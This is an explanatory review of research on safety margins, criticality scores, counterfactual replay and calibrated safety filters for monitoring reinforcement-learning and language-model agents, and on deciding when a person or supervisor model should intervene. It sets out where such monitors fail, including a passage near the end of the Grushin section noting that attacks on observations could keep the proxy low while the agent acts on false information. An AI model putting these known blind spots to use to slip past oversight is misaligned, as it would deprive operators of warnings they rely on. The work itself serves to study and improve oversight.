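Grushin and colleagues define an agent's safety margin as the number of random actions it can take, starting now, before the expected loss of reward exceeds a limit that the user chooses. They get this number in real time by looking up the current proxy score in a table built beforehand from simulations. Someone watching a robot can use a number of actions more easily than a criticality score of 6, because the size of the score depends on the network that produced it.

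### The definition

The user's limit is the tolerance, $\zeta$, in units of discounted reward. If $c(t,n;\pi)$ is the true criticality of $n$ random actions starting at time $t$, the margin is

$$s(t,\zeta;\pi) = \max\{n : c(t,n';\pi) \le \zeta \ \text{ for every } n' = 0, 1, \dots, n\}$$

Taking zero random actions causes no loss, so the margin is never below 0. A margin of 0 means that a single random action would cause a loss greater than the tolerance.

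The car from earlier is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It can coast for two steps of 0.1 seconds and still stop. Suppose its policy always brakes fully, a random action is equally likely to be braking or coasting, and the penalty for a crash is 1 point. Without discounting, the expected loss equals the probability of a crash, which happens if the car coasts for three or more of the random steps.

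| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

At a tolerance of 0.1 the margin is 2, which is also the number of steps the car can safely coast. At a tolerance of 0.5 the margin is 5, even though half of all runs with five random actions end in a crash. The tolerance limits the average loss, so a user who wants crashes to be rare has to set it far below the loss from one crash.

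Not all random actions are mistakes, either. In this example, half of them are braking, which the policy would have chosen anyway. With six possible actions, one in six would match the policy's choice on average.

The definition requires every smaller $n$ to pass because a larger number of random actions sometimes loses fewer points. Suppose one, two, three and four random actions lose the agent 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 points, and the tolerance is 0.5. Four actions pass the test even though three fail, so the rule gives a margin of 2. An operator who read a margin of 4 would wrongly assume that three mistakes are tolerable, and nobody can ensure that the agent makes exactly four.

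Such reversals can come from noise in the estimates, but they can also be real. An imperfect policy may recover badly from the position three random actions leave it in, and a fourth may happen to move it somewhere better.

### Building the lookup table

Estimating true criticality takes many simulated runs, while a proxy score takes almost no time. Grushin and colleagues therefore do the slow work in advance:

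1. Run an episode, record the proxy score at every step, and choose one state.
2. Estimate the true criticality of that state for several values of $n$. They used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Repeat over many episodes, choosing half of the states at random and the other half so that their proxy scores are spread evenly.
4. For each $n$, plot true criticality against proxy score and smooth the points into a continuous distribution.
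5. At each proxy score, find the 95th percentile of true criticality.
6. Wherever this percentile falls as the proxy score rises, raise it to its previous level.
7. For each proxy score and tolerance, store the largest tested $n$ whose percentile is within the tolerance, provided that every smaller tested $n$ also passes.

The third step is the mixed sampling described earlier. Half of the sample is chosen to spread the scores evenly. For example, if the sample already contains scores of 1, 4 and 9 and a new episode offers 5 and 6.5, the program picks 6.5, because it is 2.5 from the nearest existing score, while 5 is only 1 away. The other half is chosen at random, because an evenly spread sample alone would contain too few low-scoring states to reveal the ones that are dangerous despite their low scores.

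Smoothing is necessary because hardly any two states have exactly the same score. A percentile at one score would otherwise rest on a single state or none. The method, called kernel density estimation, replaces each point with a small bell-shaped hill and adds the hills together. A slice through the result at one proxy score, rescaled so that it sums to 1, gives the estimated distribution of true criticality there. The width of each hill along the proxy axis is

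$$H = \hat{\sigma}_p\, M^{-1/6}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_p$ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores and $M$ is the number of states. With 950 states, the width is about a third of the standard deviation. Wider hills make the percentiles steadier but blend states whose scores differ more.

The hills also have a width along the true-criticality axis, which allows for noise in those estimates but sets a minimum usable tolerance. The narrowest in the experiments had a standard deviation of 0.103. Even if every sampled state had a true criticality of exactly 0, the 95th percentile of the smoothed distribution would be about 0.17. A user who set a lower tolerance would get a margin of 0 everywhere, however safe the agent was.

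The next table shows the last two steps with invented numbers. Each entry in the middle columns is a 95th percentile of true criticality, in points.

| Proxy score | 1 action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Margin at ζ = 0.5 | Margin at ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 8 or more |
| 1–2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2–3 | 0.2 (raised from 0.1) | 0.4 (raised from 0.3) | 0.8 (raised from 0.45) | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
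| 3–4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the adjustment, the third row would have a margin of 4 at a tolerance of 0.5, larger than the margin in the row above. Raising the percentile for four actions to 0.8 reduces the margin to 2. The adjustment can only shrink margins, so it errs towards caution. If the proxy is too high for some safe states, their margins will be smaller than necessary.

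Because the table uses a high percentile, the proxy's false alarms have little effect on it. Suppose that, at one proxy score, 90% of states have a true criticality of 0 and 10% have 2. Ignoring smoothing, the 95th percentile is 2, and it would still be 2 if only 50% of the states were harmless. Dangerous states with low proxy scores can make the table overly cautious. If they make up more than 5% of the states at a low score, they reduce the margin for every state with that score. Grushin and colleagues advise looking for a better proxy if this happens often. If dangerous states make up less than 5%, they don't affect the table, even if each would lead to a loss of 100 points.

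### What the 95% refers to

A margin of 4 at a tolerance of 0.5 means that in about 95% of states with this proxy score, four random actions lose at most 0.5 points on average. It doesn't mean that four random actions have a 95% chance of losing at most 0.5 points. In the car example, the state passes the test for five random actions at that tolerance, but the car still crashes in half the runs.

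The method averages over runs before it computes any percentile, so the margin does not describe a single run. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), the two-page paper that first presented the method, describes the margin in its introduction as the largest number of random actions that have only a small, fixed chance of impairing performance by more than the tolerance. An operator could take that as a statement about a single run.

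The 95% also applies to each value of $n$ separately, but a margin of 8 depends on the percentiles for 1, 2, 4 and 8 actions. If each of these four bounds fails in a different 5% of states, all four hold in only 80% of states. A state where two random actions greatly reduce the reward will usually also violate the bound for four, so the share of states where all four hold is probably much closer to 95%.

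### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues built tables for two Atari games: Pong, and Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and shoots enemy ships. For each game they trained one agent with APE-X, an algorithm that learns $Q$ values, and one with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The proxy was the gap in $Q$ values for the APE-X agents and the gap in log-probabilities for the A3C agents. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, winning by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. The Beamrider agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, which Grushin and colleagues describe as intermediate.

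Simulating 1,000 episodes for each of the four pairs of game and algorithm took the week of computing mentioned earlier, but building the tables from the results took only seconds. Grushin and colleagues left out the 50 states with the highest proxy scores in each set because these were too sparse for reliable percentiles. The tables therefore have no entries for the most extreme scores, which a cautious user would assign a margin of 0.

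For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect unless the proxy was above 5, while sixteen had a noticeable effect even at a proxy of 1. The individual points were widely scattered, but the margins often fell steadily as the proxy rose. The paper presents this as a key result because it means a noisy proxy can still produce a usable table. The margins fell steadily partly because the method's monotonic adjustment prevents the percentile for each $n$ from falling as the proxy rises, so the margin for any given tolerance can never increase.

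The tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing how rewards are scaled. In Pong, a loss of 0.5 is half a point. In Beamrider, where an episode yields 7,000 points, a tolerance of half a point would be absurdly strict. Many training programs for Atari games count every reward as 1 regardless of its size, and if this one did, 0.5 would be half a scoring event. When the ship is destroyed, the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards, so the table doesn't show how many mistakes the ship can survive. A designer who wants that number needs a reward function that penalizes destruction.

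### How often the percentiles held

To test the percentiles, Grushin and colleagues computed them from 800 of the 1,000 states, minus the 5% with the highest proxy scores, and checked them on the other 200. For each $n$, they counted how many of the 200 had a true criticality at or below the percentile for their proxy score, with a target of 95%.

Across the 24 combinations of game, algorithm and $n$, the share ranged from 93% to 100% and fell below 95% in six. With 200 states, chance produces errors of about 1.5 percentage points, so even the lowest result is compatible with the target. The A3C agent in Pong had 97% to 100% coverage, which suggests that its margins were smaller than they needed to be. Grushin and colleagues suspect that the smoothing was too wide. Most states have low proxy scores, and wide smoothing mixes them with more critical states that have higher scores, which raises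 the percentiles.

These figures are averages over all proxy scores, so they can look right even when coverage is poor among the high scores that would set off an alarm. Suppose 20 of the 200 test states have high scores, and 5 of them exceed their percentile, along with 5 of the other 180. Coverage is 95% overall but only 75% among the high-scoring states. Reporting coverage separately for high scores would show this difference, though estimating it well would take more than 20 such states.

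The paper also includes a theoretical estimate, which is looser. Let $D$ be the number of states that effectively contribute to the percentile at one proxy score, and $\beta^*$ the coverage that the percentile really has. With 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most

$$0.95 - \beta^* \le 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\beta^*(1-\beta^*)}{D}}$$

The smoothing makes $D$ hard to define. Grushin and colleagues estimate it from the width of the hills and the spacing of the evenly sampled states, then halve the estimate to allow for the edges of the range, where states have neighbours on only one side. This gives 35 to 51 effective states, depending on the agent, and a shortfall of at most 8 to 10 percentage points. A percentile labelled 95% might therefore cover only 85% to 87% of states.

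They call this analysis very rough and rely instead on the measured coverage, which is reasonable for the average because the measurements are direct evidence. But because $D$ is small, individual entries may be unreliable. With 40 effective states, only about two lie above the 95th percentile, so one unusual state can shift an entry noticeably. By the same formula, limiting the shortfall to 2 points would take about 440 effective states.

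The short paper suggests that a user worried about hidden dangers could choose a 99% level instead. With 40 effective states, on average fewer than one would fall above the 99th percentile, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the hills. The longer paper leaves levels above 95% to future work.

### Gaps between the tested numbers

The tables cover only six values of $n$. If an agent could tolerate 3 random actions but not 4, the table would give a margin of 2 because it has no entry for 3, which errs on the safe side. A stored margin of 16 could mean a true margin anywhere from 16 to 31.

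The table can give a dangerously high margin when criticality doesn't rise steadily with $n$. Suppose the table covers 1, 2 and 4 random actions, all within the tolerance, but 3 would exceed it. The table then gives a margin of at least 4, although the correct margin is 2. The rule that every smaller $n$ must pass doesn't prevent this error, because it applies only to tested values.

Grushin and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the APE-X agent for Pong. Its 95th percentile for 32 random actions was almost always lower than for 16, and at some high proxy scores it was lower than for 8. They found that the effects of random actions could persist long after the last one. They described the agent as temporarily confused, and it sometimes lost a second point after resuming its own policy. In some cases this second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

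As a result, the table for this agent has almost no entries from 16 to 31. Any tolerance high enough to allow 16 random actions also allows 32, so the margin jumps from 8 to 32. It is unknown whether the agent could tolerate 20 or 24, which might reduce performance more than either 16 or 32. The paper recommends testing every integer up to 32 in such cases. That requires 32 estimates for each state instead of 6, so the computing would take about five weeks instead of one if each estimate took as long as before. Testing a few extra values between 8 and 32 would be a faster first check.

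Neither Beamrider agent showed the reversal, and for the A3C agent in Pong the curves for 8 and 16 actions overlapped only slightly. The check is still worthwhile for any new policy, because the reversal occurred in one of the four agents.

### Margins just before a loss

Coverage shows whether the table describes the effects of random actions correctly. Operators care more about whether the margin drops before the agent fails on its own. To test this, Grushin and colleagues ran 100 episodes of Beamrider with each agent and read the margin 1, 2 and 4 steps before the ship was destroyed. They did not repeat this for Pong, where the agents rarely lost a point.

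| Tolerance and agent | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.5, APE-X | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| ζ = 0.5, A3C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| ζ = 1, APE-X | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| ζ = 1, A3C | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

For A3C, the margin was well below average four, two and one steps before destruction. It was higher at two steps than at four, but at a tolerance of 0.5 it never exceeded a third of the average. The published mean and standard deviation one step before destruction are consistent with 47 episodes having a margin of 0 and 53 having a margin of 1.

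The APE-X result is weaker than it looks. At a tolerance of 0.5, the margin four steps before destruction was no lower than usual. One step before, it was 0 in every episode, but that is a useful warning only if the margin is rarely 0 at other times. If the margins in ordinary play were only ever 0, 1 or 2, the published average of 0.97 and standard deviation of 0.86 would put nearly 40% of all steps at 0, and an operator would have to respond to warnings for much of the game.

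### When the policy itself is the problem

The drop in margin before destruction is surprising, because true criticality tends to be low when the agent's own policy is about to fail. Suppose the agent has five possible actions and its policy is about to choose the only one that leads to destruction, for a loss of 10 points. A random action would lose 10 points one time in five, or 2 on average. The true criticality of one random action is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, so by definition the agent can tolerate at least one "mistake".

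Grushin and colleagues reply that the proxy usually stays high in such situations, because the network has learned from similar moments in which the choice of action mattered. The table then converts the high score into a low margin, so the operator gets a warning that the state's true criticality does not justify.

The explanation is plausible, and the A3C margins support it. But if it is right, the warning before a loss comes from a mismatch between the proxy and the quantity it is meant to track. The 95% level does not measure how often such warnings occur, because it only concerns losses from random actions. A policy that fails in an unfamiliar situation may also give every action a similar value, which would keep the proxy low and the margin in the table large.

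This gap is wider because Grushin and colleagues did not sample the last 32 steps of any episode, so the table contains no data from the moments just before the game was lost. The Beamrider test then used the table in those moments. They list a definition of criticality that avoids this problem as future work. Until there is one, an operator who needs to know whether the policy is heading for failure by itself should estimate that separately, for example by estimating the policy's failure probability.

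### Would watching 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

The longer paper's claim that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors is based on one measurement. In the Beamrider episodes, the proxy score just before destruction was among the top 5% of all scores in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. The APE-X figure is not in the paper's abstract.

Both figures are well above the 5% that a useless score would produce. With 100 episodes each, the statistical uncertainty is about 10 percentage points for A3C and 8 for APE-X, so the scores clearly carry some information about coming losses. However, the figures support only the proxy and not its conversion into actions, because the top 5% of states can be flagged by ranking them by proxy score, without building a table.

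Nobody intervened in the experiment. To prevent a loss, a supervisor would have to notice the warning, understand the situation and find a better action while one still existed. The 47% figure is for warnings one step before destruction, and the paper gives no margins for more than four steps before. Atari agents commonly act once every four frames in a game that runs at 60 frames per second. If these agents did too, four steps took about 0.27 seconds, barely enough time for a person to press a button in response to a light. The A3C margins were already low four steps before destruction, so a useful warning might have begun earlier than the published figures cover.

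The supervisor would also get many warnings for each loss. Episodes often have thousands of steps. In an episode of 2,000 steps, flagging the top 5% marks 100 steps, and at most one of them comes immediately before the ship's destruction. At the A3C rate, about one flagged step in 210 does. High scores probably come in clusters, which would reduce the number of separate alarms, but most alarms would still not precede a loss.

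Even a successful rescue may not reduce the total number of losses, because the rescued ship keeps flying under the same policy and may be destroyed a minute later. The right measure would be losses per thousand steps, with and without supervision.

The short paper concluded more modestly from the same figures that safety "can potentially be improved" if a human intervenes only when the proxy is very high. The evidence supports this weaker claim for A3C. A direct test would let a stronger policy take over whenever the proxy is in its top 5%, and compare the loss rate with that from takeovers at random steps. If the proxy-triggered takeovers reduced losses no more than the random ones, the warnings would be coming too late or at the wrong moments. A test with people would come next, and Grushin and colleagues list a user study as future work.

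### Replication and later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of the lookup table, so the evidence for it comes from four agents in two deterministic games, only one of which provides evidence that margins fall before a loss. Later work measures criticality differently. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that their score for small errors could trigger intervention during operation, but none of the five alternatives they compared it with counts tolerable actions. *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, scores a state by the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent's action there varies.

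The method requires a new table for each policy. Further training changes both the proxy scores and the losses that follow random actions, so an old table may no longer hold. The accuracy of a table built in a simulator also depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system, and Grushin and colleagues leave the accuracy of such transfers for later study. They also ask whether deliberate attacks on an agent's observations might lower the margin, which would make the attacks detectable. But an attack could also leave the proxy score low while the agent acts on false information, and the table would then show a large margin.

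## Finding the decisive steps of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a refund system, and feeds the results back to it. The state is the conversation so far plus the condition of the systems the agent works on, and each action is a piece of text. Uniformly random actions, which define true criticality for Atari agents, are not useful here. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has $10^{100}$ possible actions of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish that no tool accepts, so simulating them would show only the effect of a wasted turn.

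Researchers therefore need a source of plausible alternative actions. They can sample several from the agent, which shows how much the outcome depends on which one it picks. Or they can have another model propose an action, which may be one the agent would never have generated.

### Resampling one action

*CARL* samples from the agent. Its criticality score is the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action at one state varies:

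$$C(s) = \text{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward at the end of the task if the agent takes action $a$ at $s$ and then always picks the most likely next token. This rule, called greedy decoding, removes the randomness from the agent's later choices, so differences in reward come from the action at $s$.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to type either of two search queries, which lead to success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and each rate is 0.4 away from it, so the criticality is 0.4. If both queries led to the same success rate, the criticality would be 0.

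Greedy decoding can hide a real difference, because deployed agents often sample their later actions too. If one query leads to success 90% of the time and another 60%, the most likely continuation may succeed after both, giving a score of 0.

The experiment in *CARL* covered 294 states from 70 questions that an agent answered with a search engine and a browser. At more than half of these states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. At around 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4, which for a reward of either 0 or 1 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions lead to success. States just before a search or a visit to a web page were more critical than those before reading or answering, and the first few states generally mattered more than later ones.

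In one example, agents had to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. One agent found that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and immediately gave the wrong answer. Another searched once more and found her 1995 marriage to John Leventhal. The most critical state was the one where the agent could either answer or keep searching.

Resampling at every state is too slow for training, so the method uses entropy as a proxy. It samples actions and averages their negative log-probability per token, which is high when the agent's probability is spread over several options. Entropy tended to be higher at critical states, but its values overlapped with those at less critical states. The published effect size implies that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a low-criticality one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. That is good enough for deciding where to use training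 samples, but not for reliably flagging individual critical states.

The usual training method, GRPO, gives every action in a run the same credit. *CARL* instead restarts runs from high-entropy states, credits each action with the change in expected reward it brings, and skips states where it sampled only one action. For a 4-billion-parameter model limited to 32 actions, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 57.4 to 59.2. Training updated the model on 32 actions per question instead of 115.

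With a limit of 10 actions, the score rose from 57.0 to 58.4. Total computing time fell only from 423 to 404 GPU-hours, because generating the runs took as long as before. Restarting from random states gave a score of 56.2, lower than with GRPO, which suggests that the choice of states matters. The gains are modest, and the significance tests repeated only the evaluation, not the training, so they don't rule out a lucky training run.

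Like the disagreement score for robots, entropy and this criticality score are zero when the agent is confidently wrong, for example when it always refunds the wrong customer. According to *CARL*, its training is less effective than GRPO in such cases.

A second model that has read the rest of the run may notice what the agent missed. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), the second model writes advice for each step, and the agent rates its options again with the advice in its prompt. If the probability of going left rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio, about 1.1, goes into an estimate of how much better than average that action is. In a small corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, the method was as accurate with about 10 runs as ordinary averaging of returns was with about 1,000. However, it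 has to rate every possible action, which is impossible for free text. The puzzle is also so simple that the advising model is unlikely to make mistakes.

### Separating the action from later luck

Greedy decoding removes the agent's later randomness. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep that randomness and measure it separately. Like Karino and colleagues, they divide the variance of the reward into a part due to the choice of action and a part due to later events. For the two search queries, with a reward of 1 for success, the total variance is 0.25. The choice of action accounts for 0.16, the square of the 0.4 found earlier, and later events account for 0.09. If both queries succeeded half the time, the total would still be 0.25, but all of it would come from later events. The two cases can't be told apart from the overall mix of successes and failures alone.

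In one group of runs from a pilot experiment, for example, the agent correctly declined to act at the step under study every time, but the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.477 because the agent sometimes failed later.

To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues sample 8 actions at a fixed point and continue 4 times from each. Even if every action succeeded half the time, the 4-continuation averages would differ by chance, with a variance of $0.25/4 = 0.0625$. The program therefore estimates the variance among continuations of the same action, divides it by 4 and subtracts the result from the variance between the averages. Extra continuations can't make up for too few actions, since they don't reveal actions the program never sampled.

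Variation between actions is one of three conditions in their definition of a critical state. The reward must also capture how the action affects success at the task, and some action must beat a reference policy's average by a chosen amount, which they call headroom. The definition applies to types of situation that researchers have chosen in advance and given their own local reward, whereas *CARL* scores any state the agent reaches.

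They tested the diagnosis on a tool-use benchmark. In one kind of task, the tool needed for a request becomes available only a turn later. In the other, the user leaves out a necessary detail and supplies it on the next turn. The table shows the results of training only the agent's response before the missing item arrived, or only the response after.

| Missing item | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Change in accuracy |
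|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives (chosen by the diagnosis) | 0.0267 | +14.3 points |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | −4.5 points |
| Detail | Before it arrives (chosen by the diagnosis) | 0.0361 | +3.8 points |
| Detail | After it arrives | 0.0000 | +1.0 point |

The diagnosis picked the better response in both comparisons, but random guessing would do that one time in four. Each chosen response had four training runs, and each alternative had only one. The size of the variance did not predict the size of the gain, since the largest variance went with a gain of only 3.8 points. The 14.3-point improvement is convincing evidence about the task where it occurred, but two comparisons are too few to establish the general rule.

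The headroom condition makes this definition unsuitable as a safety measure. If an agent almost always chooses correctly at a step, training can improve little there, so the step does not qualify even if one mistake would be disastrous. In the pilot, the model avoided changing data prematurely about 97% of the time, which left little headroom, but an operator would still want to catch the other 3% of cases.

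### Replaying a failure with one action changed

After a failure, an engineer wants to know which step to blame. Earlier benchmarks compared a model's answer with a label from a person or another model, but several steps may be equally good places to correct a run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, also cite a finding that always naming the last step would match the label in 67% to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks. They score a diagnosis by trying it out, a method known as counterfactual replay:

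1. Restore the environment to its state just before step $t$ by re-running the recorded actions, and check that every result matches the record.
2. Replace the agent's action $a_t$ with the action $a'$ that the diagnosing model proposes.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself, $k = 5$ times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Restore the same state again, replay the original action, and let the agent continue another five times.
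5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If $p(a)$ stands for the share of continuations that succeed after action $a$ at step $t$, then

$$\text{causal repair} = p(a') - p(a_t)$$

The second term is subtracted to account for runs that would recover without a diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any diagnosis. Without this subtraction, the score would attribute those recoveries to the diagnosing model.

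The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails. In one failed run of 44 steps, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's email to him was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, which gave a repair score of 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, which gave a score of −60 points.

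The benchmark contains 62 failures. To exclude chance failures, Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and the run rarely recovered when replayed. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, achieved an average repair of 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a model. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 84 failures.

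No model repaired five of the failures. Some may have combined several mistakes, which a single action can't correct.

The last-step shortcut did much worse here than with labels. When GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, had to intervene at the last step, its repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. It still repaired some runs because a few failures consist of one missing action at the end.

Fixing a failed run by changing one step does not show that the step was the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment may fix the run. To prevent the same failure from recurring, an engineer would still need to find the step where the agent skipped the policy.

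### Repair and criticality

Repair measures how much a better action would help, while criticality measures how much a different or worse action would hurt. The two can be far apart, as three invented steps show:

| What the agent is about to do | Success rate after this action | After the best alternative | After a bad alternative | Possible repair | Loss from the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
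| Refund the correct amount | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0 points | 95 points |
| Refund the wrong amount | 5% | 85% | 0% | 80 points | 5 points |
| Reread a document | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

An operator should protect the first action and correct the second, but the score in *CARL*, a standard deviation, barely distinguishes them if the agent is confident. Suppose the agent takes the listed action 99% of the time. If it takes the bad alternative in the first row and the best alternative in the second the other 1% of the time, the scores are about 0.09 and 0.08.

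Replaying failed runs mostly finds steps like the second. If the agent handled a dangerous moment correctly, a search for repairs would not reveal the danger. The refund that scored −60 is an exception because the proposed action was worse than the agent's own, so the replay measured a loss. A tester could look for such losses deliberately by restoring successful runs and inserting plausible mistakes.

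### Explaining a failure and preventing one

In a second experiment, five models supervised runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once and did not know how the run would end. The 87 runs consisted of the 62 failures and 25 successes.

Four of the five supervisors also diagnosed the same failures afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair fell from 45.2 points in hindsight to 30.6 in live supervision, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$). It was among the best at diagnosis but the worst of the five at supervision. The other three models' scores did not differ detectably between the two tasks. Skill at diagnosis is therefore an unreliable guide to skill at supervision, though the evidence for a gap comes from one model.

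Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, and every other supervisor intervened in at least 59. Sol's problem seems to have been timing. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. It also tended to intervene earlier. After an early hint, the agent can still repeat its mistake at the later decision, and the supervisor, limited to one intervention, can't correct it. A model that diagnoses a finished run can locate the mistake and correct it there.

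The restriction to irreversible actions does not explain the gap. About 90% of Sol's valid hindsight diagnoses already named a step where a live supervisor could have acted, and those diagnoses had an average repair of 48.2 points.

Of the supervised runs, 71% failed, which is far more than most operators would accept. Sol intervened needlessly in 3 of the 25 successful runs. At that rate, if only one run in 100 failed, there would be about 12 needless interventions for each failing run. Needless interventions did little damage in this simulation, but they would take up an operator's time. The same problem arises with alarms for agents that operate computers.

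### Where replay stops working

Replay requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a training method that relies on replay, lists simulated households, a simulated shop and programming tasks as suitable. A live website may change between runs, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent to a real customer.

Editing a mistake out of an agent's history doesn't undo its effects on the environment. If an engineer deletes a mistaken refund from the conversation after the money has been sent, the agent sees a history that doesn't match the accounts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to start the replay before it or change the history and the environment together.

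Even a perfect replay can't be compared with the original run step by step. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), removing a web agent's chosen action from its list of options sent the agent to a different part of the site. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. The comparison has to use final outcomes from several continuations.

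Five continuations give a noisy estimate for a single incident. If the true success rate is 50% with and without the correction, the estimated repair has a standard error of about 32 points. Averaging over 62 failures reduces this noise in a model's overall score but doesn't help an engineer with one failed run. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise treats a finite number of replays as a noisy reference for ranking steps, even when each replay is correct.

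Canale and Soulis studied failures only from small models, and one model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 first attempts yielded three repeatable failures, and all three mostly disappeared on replay. A strong agent's failures may be mainly occasional slips, which this selection method discards.

*CARL*, *Critical-State RL* and *ReplayRCA* measure success at the task, so there is little evidence on how well their methods find steps that could cause harm. In the retail simulation, an incomplete email and a large refund to the wrong person both count as one failed run. Researchers could replace the reward with a measure of harm, but sampling from the agent would often miss the dangerous action. If the agent takes that action once in 1,000 times, 8 samples have a 99.2% chance of missing it, and the step looks harmless. A second model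 that proposes harmful but plausible actions would find more of these steps, although its proposals would not show how likely the agent is to take them.

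## Setting a threshold and acting on it during operation

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes. If the action's safety score falls below a threshold, the filter replaces the action, stops the machine or calls a person. The designer has to choose the threshold and the response together, because a slow response needs an early alarm, and early alarms are more often false.

### Why a threshold of zero fails

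If the safety value were exact, zero would be the right threshold, because failure is avoidable from every state with a positive value. But network errors and the discounting used in training can make a learned value too high, so that a state from which failure is unavoidable is classified as safe.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, measured how large these overestimates can be. They trained five safety networks for a simulated overtaking task, with the same settings but different random starting weights, and compared each network's value with the value its own backup policy achieved. For the best network, 94% of the overestimates were at most 0.87. For the worst, 94% were at most 2.37, which in this task corresponds to a clearance of about 12% of the road's width. No single threshold suits all five networks,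 so the designer has to measure each one's errors.

### Split conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples that the network did not see in training. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to unsafe actions, meaning those after which the backup policy can no longer avoid failure:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe actions and keep them out of training.
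2. Give each a danger score, such as its safety value with the sign reversed.
3. Choose the permitted error $\delta$, the chance of accepting an unsafe action, and compute $k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor$.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest danger score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

With 199 unsafe actions and a permitted error of 5%, $k = 0.05 \times 200 = 10$, so the threshold is the 10th smallest danger score.

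This works because, if a new unsafe action and the 199 come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new action's danger score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The filter accepts the new action only if its score is below the 10th smallest of the others, which puts it among the lowest 10 of the 200. The chance of that is 10/200, or 5%.

Expressed as a safety value, where higher is safer, the same threshold is the 10th highest value among the 199 unsafe actions. If that value is +0.4, the filter accepts only actions the network rates above +0.4.

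The argument does not require the network to be accurate. A poor network gives many unsafe actions high safety values, which raises the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions. Because $k$ must be at least 1, the method needs at least 19 examples of unsafe actions for a permitted error of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new actions, so one particular set of 199 may give a higher error rate. Across sets, the error rate follows a beta distribution, and in this example 95% of sets give a rate between about 2.4% and 8.4%. More calibration examples narrow this range.

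The guarantee also applies to one unsafe action at a time. If a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in a run and the filter's errors are independent, the filter has a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

An average can hide a type of danger that the filter barely detects. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. The maze contains a block that appears only in the camera image. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The planner uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change.

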